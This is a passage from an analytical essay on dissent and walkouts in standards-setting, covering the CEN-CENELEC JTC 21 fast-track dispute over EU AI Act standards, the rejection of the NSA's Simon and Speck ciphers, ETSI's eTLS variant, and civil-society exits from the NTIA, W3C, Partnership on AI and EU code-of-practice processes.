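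The other decision allowed any draft approved in the enquiry vote to be published without a separate formal vote, even if the enquiry had shown that it needed technical changes. CEN and CENELEC explained that if the formal vote was skipped, the enquiry comments would be left for the next version, which JTC 21 would start preparing immediately after publication. An outsider could therefore submit a correct and important comment, and companies could still gain a presumption of conformity by following the uncorrected text.

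The decisions became public on 22 October. Bertuzzi (2025), in *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts*, reported strong opposition from the specialists involved. The next day, MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reported that the leaders of several of the AI standards projects had asked CEN and CENELEC in a letter to restore the consensus process. They argued that the new approach broke the organizations' own rules and the core principles of standardization.

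CEN and CENELEC defended themselves the same day, calling the package "exceptional and temporary" and saying they had consulted the Annex III organizations. The working groups would still see each draft before the enquiry, and the enquiry would remain open to everyone. Supporters could add that another year of delay would also leave people unprotected, or give companies a reason to ask for weaker rules.

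The critics had the better argument on consensus. A working group that receives a nearly finished text "for information and final comments" cannot shape it as much as it could have earlier, and most outsiders cannot follow a technical draft well enough to make up for this at the enquiry. But there is less reason to think the small groups would write weaker standards. Those groups might have included independent experts with time to draft, and a large working group can also dilute a clause. The names of the people chosen and the drafts they received are not public, so outsiders cannot check.

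The letter was a good example of lawful dissent because it complained about procedure and did not need to reveal any draft. The boards could hardly have finished the standards without its signatories. A safety researcher without a leading role could have made the same complaint, but with much less effect.

The protest led the chair to draw up a plan to accommodate the experts' concerns, but it did not reverse the boards' decisions. According to the CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 Task Group Inclusiveness, the chair prepared the plan with the convenors and project leaders, so objecting publicly had evidently not excluded the project leaders from the discussion. However, at the November plenary in Copenhagen, the Commission's representatives supported the boards' decisions, and JTC 21 presented a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments. No appeal by a national body has become public.

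EN 18286, the first standard to finish the process, went through a formal vote in 2026 instead of using the shortcut. If that was because the committee had made technical changes, people who commented at the enquiry got some of what they wanted. The boards may also have wanted to avoid a second dispute.

The fast track did not produce standards quickly either. CEN and CENELEC had aimed to have the main ones available by the end of 2026, but by late October only EN 18286 had come out. Meanwhile, the postponement of the rules on high-risk systems had removed much of the urgency that the boards had used to justify their decisions. It is unclear how much of the six delayed drafts the small groups wrote, or whether any of those standards will skip the formal vote.

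Some of the pressure for speed will outlast the emergency. CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process* announces a four-week formal vote for European standards in general, which leaves a researcher little time to persuade a national committee to vote "no". On 6 October 2026 the Commission also proposed EU rules to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. The proposal would strengthen the standards bodies' duties on transparency and civil society participation, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Parliament and the member states still have to agree to it.

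### How cryptographers stopped Simon and Speck

In an older case, from cryptography, members stopped a draft text altogether. The US National Security Agency (NSA) both breaks codes and protects American systems. In 2013 it published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for small devices with little computing power, such as sensors. The United States then proposed them for an ISO/IEC standard on lightweight encryption.

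Many experts on the committee did not trust the NSA, which had designed the ciphers. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 had strengthened suspicions that the NSA had planted a weakness in Dual EC, an earlier method for generating random numbers that had also become part of an ISO/IEC standard. Delegates from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel asked why the NSA had made particular design choices and whether the ciphers had enough margin against future attacks. The NSA answered that outside researchers had published dozens of analyses and that it knew of no way to break the ciphers, and nobody had broken the full versions.

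The opponents argued that a committee should not approve a cipher whose designers had given too little reason to trust it, so they did not need to prove that there was a back door. In September 2017, Reuters made the dispute known well beyond the committee with a report based on interviews and committee emails. By then the NSA had agreed to drop all but the strongest versions, but the committee rejected these too in April 2018. Tomer Ashur, who took part as a Belgian expert, and Atul Luykx later published an account of the process, which had taken three and a half years.

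The opposition succeeded partly because national delegations backed it, so the experts could turn technical doubts into votes, which a nonprofit observer on JTC 21 cannot do. The two ciphers were also easy to reject because the standard already contained other lightweight ciphers and nobody was waiting for these two in order to comply with a law. If JTC 21 rejected its risk management standard, companies and the Commission would immediately ask what should replace it.

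It also helped that the committee could judge the ciphers separately from the rest of the standard. But a weak clause on acceptable risk in an AI standard comes with dozens of useful ones, so a national body that votes "no" because of it also gives those up, at least for a time.

Even this victory was incomplete, because later in 2018 another joint ISO and IEC committee, which deals with automatic identification, published standards for using Simon and Speck in radio tags. But Google, which had planned to use Speck to encrypt storage on cheap Android phones, developed a different method after the public criticism. Dissent can therefore influence whether companies adopt a technology, even if a committee eventually approves it.

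### How a weaker version of TLS 1.3 found another home

The second case shows more clearly how a standard's text can change. In 2018, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) finished version 1.3 of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. The new version creates a fresh secret for each connection, so someone who records encrypted traffic and later steals the server's long-term key cannot use that key to read the recording. This property is called forward secrecy.

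Banks and other operators of large data centers objected. With the older method, they could give a copy of the server's key to their monitoring equipment and decrypt traffic inside their own networks, for instance to investigate fraud or find faults. They wanted an option to keep doing this in TLS 1.3. Opponents in the IETF replied that a standard way to read the traffic would weaken a protocol that everyone uses, and that operators could monitor it by other means. Supporters presented proposals at meetings in 2017 and 2018, but the working group did not reach consensus to take them up.

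Some of the supporters then turned to ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, whose members include companies. In late 2018 ETSI published a variant of TLS 1.3 called eTLS. It lets a server reuse a key for many connections, so that monitoring equipment holding the key can decrypt them. An ordinary browser can connect to such a server as if it used normal TLS 1.3, so the user may not notice the difference.

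Opponents within the IETF could not stop ETSI from publishing the variant, but they limited its credibility. After the IETF objected to the use of its protocol's name, ETSI renamed the variant Enterprise Transport Security. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, publicly advised against using it. The main public database of software vulnerabilities also lists the variant because it lacks forward secrecy for each session. A company that adopts it can still cite an ETSI specification, but a customer who looks it up will quickly find the objections.

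That was possible partly because the IETF's mailing lists and drafts are public, which let the opponents quote the whole dispute when the text reappeared elsewhere. If a JTC 21 member helped defeat a weak clause and it then turned up in another body, the confidentiality rules would make it much harder to show that the committee had rejected it, and why.

For now, moving a weak text from JTC 21 to an industry consortium puts companies at a disadvantage, because a consortium's document gives no presumption of conformity under the AI Act. The Commission's October 2026 proposal could reduce that disadvantage. According to The Brussels Times, it would let other standards organizations contribute where a need is urgent or highly specialized, and would allow wider use of outside technical specifications under defined conditions. Those conditions therefore matter to safety researchers who expect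 to block weak clauses in JTC 21.

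## What happened when experts stayed away or walked out

One assumption in the worked model was that a researcher who leaves a committee early takes most of their credibility with them. Groups in other fields have tested this by walking out of the drafting or never taking part. No AI safety organization appears to have publicly left JTC 21, SC 42 or any other AI standards committee over a weak text. One may have left quietly, since outsiders cannot see JTC 21's membership list. In the nearest AI case, a press freedom group left the drafting of the EU code of practice for general-purpose models.

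| Who was missing | What they wanted | The text afterwards | Adoption and use | Effect on its standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy groups, US facial recognition talks, 2015 | Consent before companies identify people | No consent rule | Voluntary advice; number of users unknown | Officials still claimed consensus, but the planned enforceable code never appeared |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation, W3C, 2017 | A promise not to sue researchers and others | No such promise | Browsers and streaming services use it | Bad publicity, little practical effect |
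| Access Now, Partnership on AI, 2020 | More influence for civil society | No single text at stake | The Partnership carried on | Little visible effect |
| Reporters Without Borders, EU code of practice, 2025 | Safeguards for reliable information | Somewhat stronger than the draft it rejected | Most leading AI companies signed | Little visible effect |
| Public health experts, ISO tobacco committee, until the 2000s | No joint demand at the time | Tests that understated what smokers inhale | Written into EU law | Fell as outside evidence built up |

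Nobody knows how these texts would have read if the experts had been there to the end. Some cases contain clues, such as what companies were offering just before a walkout or what other critics won by staying.

### The facial recognition talks

In December 2013 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, announced talks on commercial facial recognition. NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process* described the goal as a "voluntary, enforceable code of conduct". Companies could choose whether to sign up, but if a company broke its public promise to follow the code, the Federal Trade Commission could pursue it for deceptive business practices.

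The privacy groups wanted companies to get people's permission in many situations before using facial recognition on them. At a minimum, they asked the companies to agree that people should be able to walk down a public street without unknown businesses tracking them and identifying them by name. The companies would not agree even to that, according to a joint statement that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2015), a digital rights group, published when the groups left. The nine signers, from organizations such as the American Civil Liberties Union and Consumer Action, included every privacy advocate who had taken part throughout the 16 months of talks.

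In *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw*, Grant (2015) said the Consumer Federation of America withdrew because companies had no incentive to accept anything that might limit their business. Cihon pointed out that the same is true of many safety standards.

The talks continued without them. Six weeks later, the remaining participants discussed two drafts, one from NetChoice, which represents online businesses, according to Next TV's *NetChoice Praises NTIA Facial Recognition Effort*. NetChoice and a biometrics trade association presented that draft at the final meeting in June 2016, as NTIA's *Agenda* (2016) shows.

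The result, NTIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use*, has no rule on consent. Companies are "encouraged" to publish a policy on face data and to "consider" whether people have enrolled voluntarily. They are also encouraged to give people control over the sharing of their face data, but this covers only sharing with unaffiliated outsiders who don't already have it. The recommendations don't cover security uses, such as catching shoplifters. A shop could identify every customer by name for marketing without asking them and still follow the recommendations.

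The walkout may not have made the text much weaker. EFF quoted an industry participant who predicted, as the groups left, that companies could still agree on transparency, notice, data security and "meaningful control" over sharing. The final text covers all four, so the companies agreed to roughly what they already accepted. If the advocates had stayed, they would probably still have lost on consent.

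If the privacy groups had stayed in the talks, they might have won firmer wording, since "meaningful control" turned into an undefined "opportunity to control". They could also have pressed companies to disown their trade associations' position. Alvaro Bedoya, a privacy scholar at Georgetown University who signed the joint statement, said that most leading companies already turned facial recognition on only for customers who chose it. In CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards*, he complained that the associations had taken a weaker position than the companies they represented.

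The walkout had a clearer effect on the status of the text. The NTIA wanted a binding agreement but settled for best practices, partly because the privacy groups withdrew, according to GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology*, a 2020 report by the US Congress's audit office. Companies therefore could not claim to follow an enforceable code that privacy advocates had helped write, but the public also lost the chance of a weak, enforceable rule.

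The privacy groups had less success in withdrawing the credibility their participation had given the process. Roberts (2016), in *Tech Industry's Facial Recognition Plan Bashed by Privacy Groups*, reported that a Commerce Department message still described the outcome as a "consensus". The Insights Association, in *New NTIA Facial Recognition Best Practices Advance Research and Consumer Privacy*, told market research firms that the "multistakeholder group" had agreed on the text. In Next TV's *Agreement Struck on Facial Recognition Best Practices*, an advertising trade body said it had spent 28 months learning from "a broad set of stakeholders", though the privacy groups had taken part for only the first 16 months.

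The NTIA is more careful on its own web page. It attributes the consensus to "a group of stakeholders" and lists the critics' statements alongside those of industry. Anyone who looks up the recommendations there can also find the objections, which is not true of a European standard.

In one of those statements, *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016), the Consumer Federation of America said the text's one merit was that it helped make the case for legislation. Congress had still not passed a law on commercial facial recognition by 2020. But the weak text did not displace the strongest existing rule, an Illinois law that had required consent since 2008. An industry attempt to get rid of that law failed in May 2016, and in January 2020 Facebook proposed to pay $550 million to settle a lawsuit under it.

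### The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the web consortium

In 2013 the W3C began work on Encrypted Media Extensions, a standard way for web browsers to play copy-protected video. US law often makes it illegal to bypass copy protection, even for otherwise lawful purposes. EFF feared that companies would use such laws against security researchers, archivists and people who adapt video for viewers with disabilities.

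The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) first objected to the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) making a DRM standard for HTML at all. According to Techdirt's *EFF Resigns From W3C After DRM In HTML Is Approved* (2017), Netflix and the Hollywood studios wanted the standard, and the W3C left little room for argument about whether to have one. As a compromise, EFF then offered to stop opposing the standard if W3C members signed a covenant promising not to use anti-circumvention laws, which restrict bypassing DRM, against people doing legitimate work.

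EFF (2017) complained in its appeal that the W3C's leaders never asked the members to decide on a covenant. The consortium's director, Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, overruled the objections on 6 July 2017. The Ethereum Foundation (2017), which supports the Ethereum blockchain, had also lodged a formal objection that April.

EFF's appeal was the first in the W3C's history, and it forced a vote. Of the 185 members who took part, 108 supported publication, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained. *EFF Resigns From W3C* (Tsai, 2017) quotes a post in which EFF's Cory Doctorow put support at 58.4%, counting abstentions. Without them, it was about 65%. Either way, this was a deep split for an organization that normally works by consensus. The W3C published the standard on 18 September, and EFF resigned the same day.

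EFF's departure had no effect on the text of the standard, because EFF stayed until the W3C had finished it. EFF spent more than four years opposing the standard from within the consortium and did not win the covenant, but its opposition did put the size of the disagreement on the public record.

In its resignation letter, EFF accused the W3C of lending the project "its patent pool, its staff support, and its moral authority", which is the legitimation argument applied to a whole organization. But the companies did not need much moral authority, because Netflix and Amazon were already using the technology, according to Digital Digest's *EFF Resigns from W3C Over DRM Row* (2017), and the main browsers supported it. Berners-Lee defended the project on practical grounds, arguing that encrypted video is "safer in the browser" than in a separate app, as quoted in MacSurfer's *EFF resigns from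 W3C in wake of EME DRM standardisation*.

Streaming services kept using the standard after EFF left because it met a need. Companies will similarly follow harmonized standards to get the presumption of conformity.

### Access Now and the Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that large technology companies founded in 2016, brings together companies, academics and civil society groups to discuss AI and produce guidance. Access Now, a digital rights group, joined hoping to help develop policies and accountability for AI. It said at the time that ethical principles were only a first step and needed binding safeguards alongside them.

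Access Now left the Partnership on AI after about a year as a member. In its resignation letter, published on 13 October 2020, it complained of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" and said it had not found that the Partnership changed its member companies' attitudes (Access Now, 2020). Green, a scholar of technology and government, quoted both complaints on Twitter and praised Access Now for "recognizing the power in resigning".

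That power is hard to see in what followed. According to VentureBeat, the Partnership's director, Terah Lyons, replied that it worked closely with companies to adjust their behavior. In the *Partnership on AI 2020 Annual Report*, Lyons's acting successor, Finlay, presented the Partnership as a community that AI critically needed.

No draft was under negotiation when Access Now resigned from the Partnership, so the case cannot show whether leaving makes a text weaker. It better illustrates how members' names lend credibility to a text. VentureBeat noted that the Partnership published its members' names but rarely revealed which of them had contributed to a given policy paper. A reader could therefore assume that Access Now supported a paper it had never worked on. Resigning removed its name from all future papers at once, which was easier than publicly disowning each one. At JTC 21, by contrast,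 members' names stay private and officials cite "civil society" in general, so one group's resignation does very little to weaken that claim.

### Reporters Without Borders and the EU code of practice

Independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote the code of practice for general-purpose models, and hundreds of companies and organizations, including Reporters Without Borders (RSF), commented on the drafts. The process did not require consensus, so a participant who stayed could not have held up the text through sustained opposition.

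The third draft, of 11 March 2025, let providers choose whether to assess many risks to fundamental rights and democracy. On 2 April RSF announced that it was leaving. Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations* reports that RSF cited the lack of safeguards for the right to information and the technology industry's "overwhelming influence". RSF's director general, Thibaut Bruttin, said the draft contained no concrete provision against the dangers AI poses to access to reliable information. *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (De La Feld, 2025) also quotes his refusal to play "les idiots utiles", or useful idiots, an unusually blunt statement of the legitimation argument.

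The complaint about industry had some support. That spring, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl concluded that large technology companies had enjoyed "structural advantages" from early in the process, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*.

Other critics protested without leaving. On 25 March, leading members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act told the Commission in a letter that risks to fundamental rights and democracy were never meant to be optional. Civil society groups taking part in the drafting made a similar complaint in a joint letter, 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), and added child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent to the list of risks.

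The final code, published in July 2025, addressed some of the critics' concerns. Under its safety chapter (European Commission, 2025), companies listing a model's systemic risks will draw on examples that include risks to "freedom of expression and information", risks to democratic processes, and both kinds of abusive image. They must also consider four specified risks, including large-scale manipulation that could undermine democratic processes. The chapter's sources of risk include a model's tendency to produce misinformation or obscure where information came from.

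RSF had asked for concrete provisions, but these are mostly headings. A company could consider the risk to reliable information, decide it was not systemic for its model, and do nothing more. The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) welcomed the new references to democracy but found them "too vague".

RSF's departure may have helped, but others are more likely to have influenced the drafters. The legislators wrote a week before RSF left, and the Commission had reason to fear a public quarrel with them over what their own law meant. The improvements also fit the joint complaints about rights, democracy and abusive images better than RSF's narrower one. The evidence for RSF's influence would be stronger if the final code contained something that only RSF had requested.

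RSF's exit did little visible harm to the code's standing. The Commission and the member states' AI Board confirmed the code as an adequate way to show compliance, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, for the opposite reason to RSF's. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) reports Meta's objection that parts of the code went far beyond the AI Act.

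The Commission could also still point to broad participation after one press freedom group left. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) credited input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including AI safety experts and civil society organizations.

Some of the critics who stayed later vouched for the result. WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) called it "more balanced" than the drafts, although the human rights group still thought that companies' interests had come first. Brando Benifei, one of the legislators behind the March letter, endorsed it with a colleague as a "compromise that retains core protections", according to MLex (2025). Praise from critics of an earlier draft probably helps the Commission more than praise from people who never complained. Critics who stay may therefore improve a text and also make it more trusted, which is a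 problem only if the improvements are too small to deserve that trust.

### The tobacco committee

The longest-running case involves experts' absence rather than a walkout. In *Whose standard is it, anyway?* (2001), Stella Bialous and Derek Yach studied ISO's tobacco committee using internal tobacco company documents that US lawsuits had made public. They found that the industry, working through a research association called CORESTA, played a major part in producing the evidence and proposing the methods that became ISO standards, including the machine tests for tar and nicotine.

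In the ISO test, a machine takes a 35-milliliter puff lasting two seconds, once a minute. It leaves open the tiny holes in many filters, which let in air that dilutes the smoke. But people cover the holes with their lips or fingers, and they take bigger or more frequent puffs until they have enough nicotine. A smoker who takes a 55-milliliter puff every 30 seconds draws in 110 milliliters a minute, about three times as much as the machine.

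Cigarettes with many holes scored well on the test but could still deliver plenty of tar. Companies sold them as "light" or "mild", and many worried smokers switched to them instead of quitting. A manufacturer could meet this weak standard without making smoking any safer.

Governments relied on the tests despite the absence of health experts from the committee. A 2001 EU directive limited cigarettes to 10 milligrams of tar, measured by the ISO method, and the directive that replaced it in 2014 kept the method. Nobody seems to have minded that the industry had done so much of the work, perhaps because few lawmakers knew. The absence of the right experts can make a committee look illegitimate only if someone tells people about it, as Bialous and Yach eventually did.

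If health experts had joined from the start, they might well have approved the test and lent it their authority. In 1966, the US Public Health Service advised that cigarettes with less tar and nicotine would probably do less harm, and the next year the US Federal Trade Commission adopted a very similar test outside ISO. Health experts could have done more good once it was clear that smokers compensated for weaker smoke, though by then they would have been arguing against a method that governments and companies already used.

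Bialous and Yach urged health groups to take part in ISO's work, both directly and through national standards bodies. Health authorities also developed their own methods. Canada required companies to report results from a more intense smoking test, with bigger, more frequent puffs and the filter's ventilation holes blocked. In 2005, the World Health Organization set up a network of laboratories, and in 2012 the network published a method based on Canada's. ISO followed with its own intense test in 2018.

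That year, the Dutch public health institute tested cigarettes using the intense method and found tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide levels at least twice as high as manufacturers had declared. But the EU's legal limits were still based on the old ISO method. Dutch health campaigners challenged the use of that method, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice upheld it, although it held that ISO standards the EU had not published could not bind the public in general.

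Lawmakers acted faster on the misleading words. The EU banned "light" and "mild" on cigarette packs from 2003, and the United States did so in 2010. Neither had to wait for ISO to change its test. A rival method was a good way to show that the standard was weak, but replacing a standard already written into law took far longer. Safety researchers who design better AI tests outside the committees could face the same delay if the Commission cites a weak standard first.

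### Leaving together, and saying why

Only the privacy groups left as a bloc, and theirs is the only walkout that clearly changed the outcome. The process may explain this as much as their unity does. The NTIA wanted an agreement among all stakeholders, so losing every privacy advocate defeated its purpose. The W3C could settle the matter with a vote, and the experts drafting the EU code did not need anyone's consent. JTC 21 falls in between, because it seeks consensus but also votes.

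People can also refuse together without leaving. A coalition of European creators' organizations negotiated over the EU code and related documents to the end, then jointly rejected the outcome on 30 July 2025, according to the European Federation of Journalists, a coalition member. The 57 votes against the W3C standard also came from members who stayed in the organization. Neither refusal stopped the text, but both groups kept all their chances to improve it, and the organizers could not truthfully say that everyone agreed.

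All four walkouts were public and came with stated reasons, which limits what can be concluded from them. Groups that leave quietly rarely appear in the news or the literature, so there are almost no quiet exits to compare with these. A quiet exit probably has less effect, because officials can keep citing the group's earlier participation and nobody will correct them. The facial recognition case suggests that they may do this even after a public exit. But the privacy groups' statement was still useful five years later, when auditors told Congress why the talks had failed. Metzinger got a similar hearing by publishing detailed criticism without resigning.

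These cases also bear on the worked model, in which leaving a closed committee cut *c* from 0.10 to 0.02. Joining is still worthwhile with a smaller drop, but only if *c* ends up below 0.04, the point at which the average loss equals the average gain of 2.8. The researcher therefore has to take back more than 60% of the credibility by leaving. None of the walkouts provides good evidence of a drop that large, but nobody measured public or official trust before and after. Continued use of these texts is a poor substitute for that measurement, since companies had other reasons to use them.

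Timing makes it harder for a member of JTC 21 to explain publicly why they left. EFF and RSF could point to published drafts, but a researcher who leaves before the public enquiry cannot quote the confidential clause that prompted the decision. Waiting for the enquiry would let the researcher quote it, but they would still have been a member when the committee approved the draft. A researcher could instead leave early with a short statement of the general reason, then publish the detailed criticism on the day the enquiry opens.
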